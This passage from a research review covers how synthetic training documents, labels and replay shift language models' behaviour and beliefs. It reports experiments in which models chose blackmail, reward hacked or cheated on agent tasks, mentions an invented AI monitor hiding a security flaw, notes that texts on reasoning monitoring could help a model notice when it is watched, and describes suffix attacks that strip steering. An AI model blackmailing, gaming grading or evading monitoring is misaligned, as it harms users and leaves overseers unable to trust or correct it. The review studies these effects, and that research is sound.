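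An implanted fact can also change unrelated beliefs. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call one such change *reality drift*. They finetuned models on documents about an AI with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself or showing strong concern for animals, then asked whether various people, companies and products were real or fictional. Before finetuning, Qwen3-14B gave a 3% probability that Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, was real. Afterwards it gave 53%. For Harry Potter, the probability rose from 1% to 55%.

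A constant shift in the odds of "real" could produce large increases like these without any loss in how well the models rank real things above fictional ones. To distinguish such a shift from a loss of ranking, the table compares the gap in the models' answers with how well a probe of their internal activity ranked the same things.

| Model | Gap between real and fictional, before | After | Probe AUROC, before | After |
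|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 85 points | 39 points | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 points | 50 points | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Llama's answers changed greatly but its internal ranking barely changed, which looks like a shifted base rate for the answer "real". In Qwen, the ranking also got worse, and dividing the odds by a constant could not repair it. However, the probes were trained on the original models, so part of this decline may mean only that the information had moved elsewhere in the network.

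The spread of false beliefs has limits. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, a model finetuned on one false fact still registered other false facts as false, although it became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Five false claims from Mayne and colleagues caused less drift in Qwen than the documents about AI habits. The false claims reduced the gap between real and made-up things from 87 to 67 points, compared with 31 points after the documents about habits.

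The stage of training matters too. Nutter and colleagues trained a model on the documents about concern for animals, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, before training it to follow instructions. The resulting model gave unrelated made-up things a probability only 5 points higher than a control model did, compared with roughly 30 points higher when the documents came after instruction training. The difference in stage may not explain the whole gap, because the later finetuning on the documents seems to have included no ordinary text.

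### Conduct and facts about AI

These results matter for documents about well-behaved AI because such documents can change both a model's own behaviour and its estimate of how often AI systems in general misbehave. The model's own behaviour doesn't need to match any external frequency. If developers want it never to blackmail anyone, the right rate is zero, whatever other AI systems do, and the training is meant to move the model towards zero. The estimate, however, should match the facts, and a developer's decision to write a million stories about honest AI is not evidence about how often AI systems misbehave, just as copying a patient's record is not evidence that the disease has spread.

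Suppose AI agents cheat on 20% of a certain kind of task, and a model estimates this rate correctly. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, positive documents cut the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of 8. If they cut the odds of cheating in the model's estimate by the same factor, the estimate would fall from 20% to 3%. Anyone who used that estimate to decide how closely to supervise AI agents would supervise them too little.

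The starting estimate may also be wrong. Brazilek and Tidmarsh argue that real examples in pretraining text overwhelmingly show aligned chatbots, while discussions of future superintelligent AI focus on misalignment. A model could therefore be too optimistic about chatbots and too pessimistic about superintelligent AI. Adding positive documents might improve an estimate that was too pessimistic, but choosing the right number requires knowing the true rate. A model's description of its own record is also a factual claim, so if training makes the model behave better, its estimate of its own misbehaviour should fall.

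Some of the added documents look like factual reports. One example that OpenAI reproduces from the negative documents is a news feature about an invented controlled study in which an AI monitor stays silent about a security flaw. A film plot is not presented as fact, but the results with warning notices suggest that a model may not distinguish fact from fiction during training.

The test that Tice and colleagues used cannot distinguish how a model behaves from how it expects AI to behave. It measures how a model predicts an "AI assistant" will act, and before post-training, predicting what the assistant does and playing the assistant are the same task. Their tests of general ability provide little evidence about whether the models' estimates of AI behaviour changed.

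The closest evidence comes from the model that Nutter and colleagues trained on the animal documents before instruction training. It scored 46 out of 100 for showing concern for animals, compared with 29 for the control. It also gave a probability of about 94% that things invented for the documents were real, compared with 53% for the control. So behaviour and factual belief shifted together, while unrelated beliefs barely changed. But believing that an invented laboratory exists is different from misjudging how often AI systems misbehave.

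No study seems to have measured both a model's conduct and its estimates of AI misbehaviour before and after adding such documents. A direct test would be to ask models trained with and without them how often named AI systems had cheated in published evaluations, compare the answers with the actual rates, and give the same models agent tasks in which they could cheat. If their conduct improved and their estimates stayed accurate, developers could change conduct without changing those estimates. The results could also help explain the effect. OpenAI describes self-fulfilling misalignment as a result of models' beliefs about how AI systems are expected to behave. If that is right, conduct may be hard to change without changing some belief.

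### Filtering or adding

Developers could avoid using false documents by removing texts about misaligned AI instead. Tice and colleagues prefer adding positive documents, partly because this reduced misaligned choices more than filtering did. They also argue that a model trained on filtered text has seen almost no examples of an AI facing a high-stakes decision, so it probably knows little about why an AI might deceive people. Their positive documents, by contrast, often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. They expect filtering to make models much worse at reasoning about AI risk, and so less useful to policymakers and safety researchers.

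That expectation is plausible but untested. The filtered model scored almost the same as the unfiltered one on general tests, but these did not examine knowledge of AI risk. Both approaches could also make a model's factual estimates less accurate. Filtering removes real information about misbehaviour, while adding positive documents keeps that information but surrounds it with invented cases. Tice and colleagues do think some filtering is useful, for example of detailed texts about how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because those texts could help the model work out when it is being watched.

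The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that the effect matters much in practice. Its essay *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which predates the study by Tice and colleagues, responds to people who wanted the group to stop publishing scenarios about dangerous AI. The group mainly argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. For example, Claude seems to share its developer's interest in animal rights, although most writers on the internet care less about the subject. The group expects post-training's influence to grow as companies spend more on training models to solve problems, which may teach the models to put success ahead of following instructions.

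The essay also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which training on documents that described Claude as a frequent reward hacker made the model more likely to reward hack, that is, to exploit flaws in how its work is graded. Every kind of post-training that addressed its behaviour then sharply reduced this tendency. AI Futures concludes that such effects occur only when the documents are unusually prominent and little later training counters them.

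Later evidence is mixed. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, the effect on behaviour survived post-training, but OpenAI found that it mostly faded after reasoning training and on less similar tests. Other researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about good values and reported that, before post-training, it never chose blackmail in a test where a control model did so 19% of the time. Nutter and colleagues tested versions of both models that had also gone through reinforcement learning, and found rates of 32.5% for the model trained on the documents and 45% for the control. With 400 samples per model, that difference is unlikely to be chance, but post-training had removed most of the documents' benefit.

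A reader of the AI Futures essay objected that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining when a situation differs enough from its post-training. This fits Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail results. If the reader is right, the effect would matter most in unusual situations, where developers have the least evidence about how a model behaves.

AI Futures also argues that one more story makes little difference. If there are 2,000 stories about good AI and 2,000 about bad AI, another bad one changes the odds by only 0.05%. This is a good reply to people who want individual writers to keep quiet, but it doesn't apply to a developer who makes synthetic documents 1% of the training data. If the effect proved serious, the group would want companies to clean their data or give models special instructions about such texts. Tice and colleagues expect that kind of data cleaning to harm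 a model's understanding.

The argument about post-training is also weaker for factual estimates than for conduct. Training on mathematics, code and polite conversation includes little that would correct a model's wrong estimate of how often AI agents cheat. A false belief could therefore outlast the change in conduct, though nobody has tested this.

In *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, Variengien (2026) objects to the added documents because they interfere with a model's beliefs about the world. A capable model might recognise the documents as fabricated and come to distrust its developers for trying to mislead it. Variengien calls this scenario speculative and prefers honest training data, such as Claude's constitution, which sets out ethical principles without trying to change the model's beliefs about the world.

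One reply to Variengien was that developers need not deceive the model, since they can tell it that the stories are synthetic and explain their purpose. It also cited Slocum and colleagues' finding that a source's apparent reliability made little difference. Another reply was that models have no reason to expect their training data to be natural, and will see synthetic documents made for many other purposes. Variengien answered that the Slocum experiments used about 20 million tokens, far fewer than the billions in alignment pretraining, and knew of no good study of how synthetic data on that larger scale affects beliefs.

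Telling the model the truth about the documents might prevent distrust, but it may not stop them from distorting its factual estimates. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models came to believe plausible false claims even when every document began with a warning that it was false.

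## Methods meant to steer without moving everything else

Prior correction can undo the balancing of the clinic's records because the developer knows the class proportions before and after. A developer also knows how many documents they added to a language model's training data, but can't divide every prediction by one number, because the effect of the added documents varies with the text. The developer can instead label each document with its kind or source. The model can then learn to predict each kind separately, and the developer can request one kind when using the model.

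In the earlier dragon example, upsampling the friendly stories 20 times raised the probability of a smile after a neutral opening from 9.6% to 33.7%. Suppose every story had carried the label "friendly" or "dangerous". The model could then learn that the dragon smiles in 40% of friendly stories and 2% of dangerous ones, whatever the share of each. To recover the original probability, the developer would run the model once under each label and average the results by the original shares:

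0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2% = 9.6%.

For a longer text, the source formula gives the weights, using the original shares. This is prior correction applied to sources. It requires one run per label, so it is practical for two kinds of story but not for thousands of websites. Researchers who train with labels have mostly pursued the simpler goal of getting a model to produce the kind of text they request.

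### Good and bad sentences

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to controlling unwanted behaviour. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. In one experiment, a classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it according to the score. When they used the model, they started the text with the good label. This method, called *conditional training*, builds on earlier models such as CTRL (2019), which used labels for a text's source.

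The average toxicity score of the generated text was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training. The labels used in conditional training also reduced leaks of personal information and violations of a code style guide. Labelling from the start of training worked better than labelling only in the second half, with personal information scores of 0.0013 and 0.0018 respectively.

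Discarding the bad documents reduced unwanted text about as well as labeling them. But on two of the three tasks, discarding also moved the model's predictions furthest from GPT-3's, which the researchers took as a sign of lost ability. A model trained with labels still learns from the bad text. It was slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse at programming.

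Asking a model for text with a given label also changes how often it produces anything correlated with that label. Sentences about war or abuse are probably more likely to be labeled bad, so asking for good text may make those subjects rarer along with insults. Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training made the generated text less varied. Their comparison with GPT-3 would not show whether the model's probabilities were still right, because it compares them with another model's probabilities rather than with how often things occur.

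### Web addresses and a final unlabelled phase

Most users will not add a label to their prompts, so a model also has to work without one. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) address this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training and left the domain out for the last 10%.

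The main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. It averaged 56.7% on ten tests without any address in the prompt, compared with 55.7% for a model trained the ordinary way, which needed 240 billion tokens to do as well. The model needed some unlabelled text in training, since one trained only on labelled documents averaged 50.3% when used without labels. Leaving 10% of documents unlabelled throughout training gave 56.4%, so the order mattered less than including some unlabelled text.

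After the unlabelled phase, addresses could still steer the model. Given a Wikipedia address, it produced toxic text several times less often than an ordinary model given no address. On questions about everyday knowledge, its accuracy was 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The address therefore affected the model's answers as well as its style. Even an invented address, factquizmaster.com, improved the answers.

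Replacing every address with a random string produced a model that performed just as well when used without addresses. The addresses therefore seem to help mainly by showing which documents belong together. Steering with an invented address must depend on something else, presumably the meaning of words in it such as "fact" and "quiz", which a random string would not convey.

A developer might also use the last phase to protect base rates, by upsampling a source while the documents have labels and then training on unlabelled documents in their original proportions. Since a model fits its most recent data best, the last phase might restore the original odds for unlabelled prompts, much as recalibration does for a classifier. Gao and colleagues did not test this because they were trying to train with less data.

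### Short prompts that don't reveal the source

Labels can make a model worse at working out a text's source for itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They generated symbol sequences from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five two-way choices. Half of the training sequences began with labels that revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices, and the other half had no labels. The researchers gave each model the start of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether the model continued it grammatically.

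| Choices revealed by labels | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

On prompts of five symbols, the models trained on detailed labels failed almost completely. Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from each network's internal activity. On short prompts, these did no better than chance for the models with three or five labels. They explain that labels make each grammar easier to learn but give the model less practice at inferring which grammar it is seeing. That inference is easy with longer prompts, and there moderate labelling helped.

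This seriously limits steering, because short, neutral prompts are also where the mixture's base rates matter most. Real web text and a final unlabelled phase may have prevented the problem in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, but their tests usually included five worked examples in the prompt, which makes the context long.

### A separate channel for the label

If the label is part of the prompt, other text in the prompt can outweigh it. The source formula implies that a few sentences in the style of Reddit raise the odds that the rest of the text comes from Reddit. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Steerable by Design* by giving the label its own input. One network takes a list of features that the next passage should or should not have. A second network generates the text and can use the first one's output but can't change it.

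The labels describe content in much more detail than "good" or "bad". The researchers ran each passage through an existing language model and used a *sparse autoencoder* to split the model's internal activity into recurring patterns. They grouped 7,208 of these patterns into 844 features, so a developer does not have to decide before training which traits to control. The researchers also spliced together passages from different documents so that the preceding text would be less useful for predicting the next passage and the model would rely on the features.

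A developer using the model can set the features from example texts or a one-sentence description. The researchers asked the model to include a given concept in its replies, then let an attacker try to remove it by adding a suffix to the prompt. In one attack, another language model proposed up to eight suffixes. The 3-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its concept score when the features came from examples and 88% when they came from a description. Two stronger open models given only an instruction in the prompt kept 26% and 19%.

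Pythia, an open model of similar size, is a fairer comparison. The researchers finetuned it on the same steered conversations, with the concept written in the prompt. Steering was stronger in Pythia than in the new model before the attack, and Pythia kept 85% of its score afterward. The difference between the models was clearer against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which defeated 21 of Pythia's 47 steered concepts but only 2 of the new model's 37. The separate channel therefore seems to add robustness, though an attacker who could write directly into the network's internal layers removed most of the steering.

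The new model scored 35.0% on the knowledge test MMLU, below the 38.6% Pythia scored after similar finetuning. Castillo and colleagues attribute the loss to training on the same data nearly ten times. They repeated the data partly because labelling takes a lot of computing. It used 5–10% of their computing budget, but would need about half as much computing as pretraining if the model saw each document only once.

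Without steering, the model selects its own features. It learns to predict the probability that each feature will appear in the next passage, and with ideal training these probabilities would match the real frequencies. But when generating text, it selects the features with the highest and lowest predictions instead of drawing each one at its predicted rate, so a feature with a 10% chance may never appear where it should appear one time in ten. Splicing also makes sudden changes of subject more common in training than in real documents. Either the selection rule or the splicing could distort the unsteered model's base rates, even if steering works perfectly.

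### An invented word for bad behaviour

Some finetuning data teach a useful skill together with a bad habit. *Inoculation prompting* tries to keep only the skill by instructing the model to misbehave during finetuning and removing the instruction afterwards. Both a well-behaved and a badly behaved assistant might follow such an instruction, so the bad examples barely change the odds that the model is one rather than the other. They are therefore weak evidence of how it should behave without the instruction.

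O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with an invented word in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. A new word has no meaning until training gives it one, and developers can prevent the model from producing it. They trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave in a quarantine mode, which the new word names, and behave well otherwise. They then finetuned the model on about 18,000 examples of dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with the word in the system prompt, and tested it without the word.

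| System prompt in the test | Risky advice | Other misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant, model without the documents | 49% | 41% |
| Plain assistant | 21% | 17% |
| Assistant in "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Assistant in "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Assistant in "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The documents more than halved misbehaviour under the plain prompt, though harmless features of the advice, such as being in German or Shakespearean English, still carried over to other answers. Using the ordinary word "quarantine" in the prompt restored nearly all the misbehaviour, even without the invented word. The same prompts had produced almost no misbehaviour before the model trained on the dangerous advice. The invented word had acquired a meaning, as intended, and the misbehaviour then spread to words with similar meanings.

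Documents about AIs that, in quarantine mode, turn every conversation to baking also reduced misbehaviour somewhat, so part of the effect comes from having a special mode at all. Adding more documents did not reliably help. In a separate series of runs, risky advice fell to 26% with 300 million tokens but rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest negation neglect as a possible reason, since every document describes misbehaviour and then limits it to one mode. The method was also ineffective in a 30-billion-parameter model and only partly effective in a 550-billion-parameter one, though they had tuned the settings only for a model between these two sizes.

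The simpler inoculation prompt led to risky advice less often than the midtraining documents did, and to other misbehaviour about as often. In one reinforcement learning experiment, however, the midtraining documents kept misbehaviour low in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. On the whole, the invented word does not yet justify the extra training.

### Facts that apply only when the prompt contains them

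A label can also control beliefs. The document tag used by Slocum and colleagues kept the model from bringing up a drug in unrelated conversations, but the model still believed the implanted claims about the drug. Sutradhar and Roger put the false fact in the tag. In training, each synthetic document followed a tag containing the fact it assumed, and the loss was computed only on the document. After training, a developer can write any new fact in the tag, and removing the tag should restore the original belief.

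Limiting the false belief to prompts with the tag took additional data. The researchers paired some documents with true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary questions, answered by the original model, with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact. Without these additions, the rate of false belief when the prompt had no tag was 56% even at the lowest learning rate they tried. With them, it stayed at the original model's level at that learning rate but rose at higher ones.

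In one test of the beliefs under challenge, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The tagged model maintained the belief more often than a model given the fact in an ordinary prompt, but less often than one finetuned on that single fact. Blatantly false claims and claims about events after the model's training data ended were the hardest to maintain. Further training that penalised mentioning the tag improved results on this test but slightly weakened belief on questions that assumed the true fact.

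This weakness helps developers who want a reversible change, since a belief that depends on the prompt is easier to remove, but it is a problem for safety tests that need the model to be sincerely mistaken. The problem may grow with model size. A 27-billion-parameter model acted on the tagged facts about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so it was mostly following the tag.

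Scores on three tests of general ability did not change by more than chance variation. The tagged model also mostly avoided the reality drift seen in models finetuned on single facts. The added true facts and ordinary questions may explain part of the difference.

### Mixing in ordinary data

Several of these methods also use *replay*, which mixes data like that from earlier training into a later stage. Half of the tokens in the quarantine midtraining were ordinary pretraining text. Replay requires no labels and is usually used to stop a model from forgetting what it learned earlier.

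Replaying pretraining data can also improve the new skill. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on web text, then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing the right amount of web text back into the second stage lowered the loss on the new material. In the best case, reaching the same loss without replay would have needed 1.87 times as much new material. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, replay raised success at web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Replay helped most when the model had seen little of the new material in pretraining, and it didn't help when three quarters of that material was already there.

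Kotha and Liang measured only the new task, so their results don't show what replay preserves. The source formula suggests that replay would reduce a change in base rates without removing it. Suppose a certain kind of document makes up 0.1% of pretraining, and a developer finetunes on that kind alone. If the developer then mixes in an equal amount of replayed text, that kind still makes up about 50% of the final stage. With nine times as much replayed text, it makes up about 10%, and the odds of seeing it are still about 111 times their pretraining value. How far the model moves towards these proportions depends on how long the final stage lasts.

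Replay also preserves only what the replayed text covers, so replaying ordinary web pages probably does little to protect facts they seldom mention. Outside developers often can't replay the original data. Llama's pretraining data are unreleased, for example, so Kotha and Liang used a public substitute. *Thomson* (2026) reports that replacing a public replay mixture with a curated one raised scores by 5.4 percentage points on code and 7.2 points on questions about medical papers. These gains mean that replay moved the model towards a new mixture instead of keeping it at the old one.

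### Steering, leakage and calibration compared

The studies used different models and tests, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. It omits weighting a source's loss at fixed exposure because that changes the odds without giving the model any label to condition on.

| Method | Steering | When the label is absent | Factual accuracy or general ability | Calibration in main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
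| Good and bad labels (Korbak and colleagues) | Toxicity score about 13 times lower | No result | Last-word prediction slightly better, programming worse | None |
| Web addresses (Gao and colleagues) | Everyday knowledge 54–61%, depending on the address | Works normally after the unlabelled phase | Average up 1 point | None |
| Grammar labels (Higuchi and colleagues) | Lower loss when labels are given | Fails on very short prompts | Facts not involved | In an appendix, no significant difference |
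| Separate channel (Castillo and colleagues) | 88–92% of the concept score kept under one attack | Model predicts its own features | MMLU about 4 points lower | None |
| Invented word (O'Brien and colleagues) | Risky advice down from 49% to 21% | Similar words bring it back, up to 51% | No large loss of ability | None |
| Facts in the prompt (Sutradhar and Roger) | 86% belief on simple questions | Little leakage with added ordinary data | Three ability tests unchanged | None |
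| Replay (Kotha and Liang) | Up to 1.87 times the data efficiency | No label | Gains on the new task only | None |

The one calibration test compared the grammar models' confidence in the next symbol with how often they were right. Expected calibration error fell during training both with and without labels, and the final difference was not significant. The average loss on the symbol after a short prompt was also nearly identical across the models, which is hard to reconcile with the drop from 81% to 0% in grammatical continuations. This may be because the models always continued with the most probable symbol, so a tiny difference in probability could make a whole sequence ungrammatical. If so, two models can be about equally well calibrated on average and still behave very differently.

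The test also provides little evidence about rebalancing. All 32 grammars were equally common in both the labelled and unlabelled sequences, so there was no change in base rates for the models to learn. A more informative test would make one grammar 20 times as common in the labelled sequences only, then check whether the models gave it too high a probability after a short unlabelled prompt.
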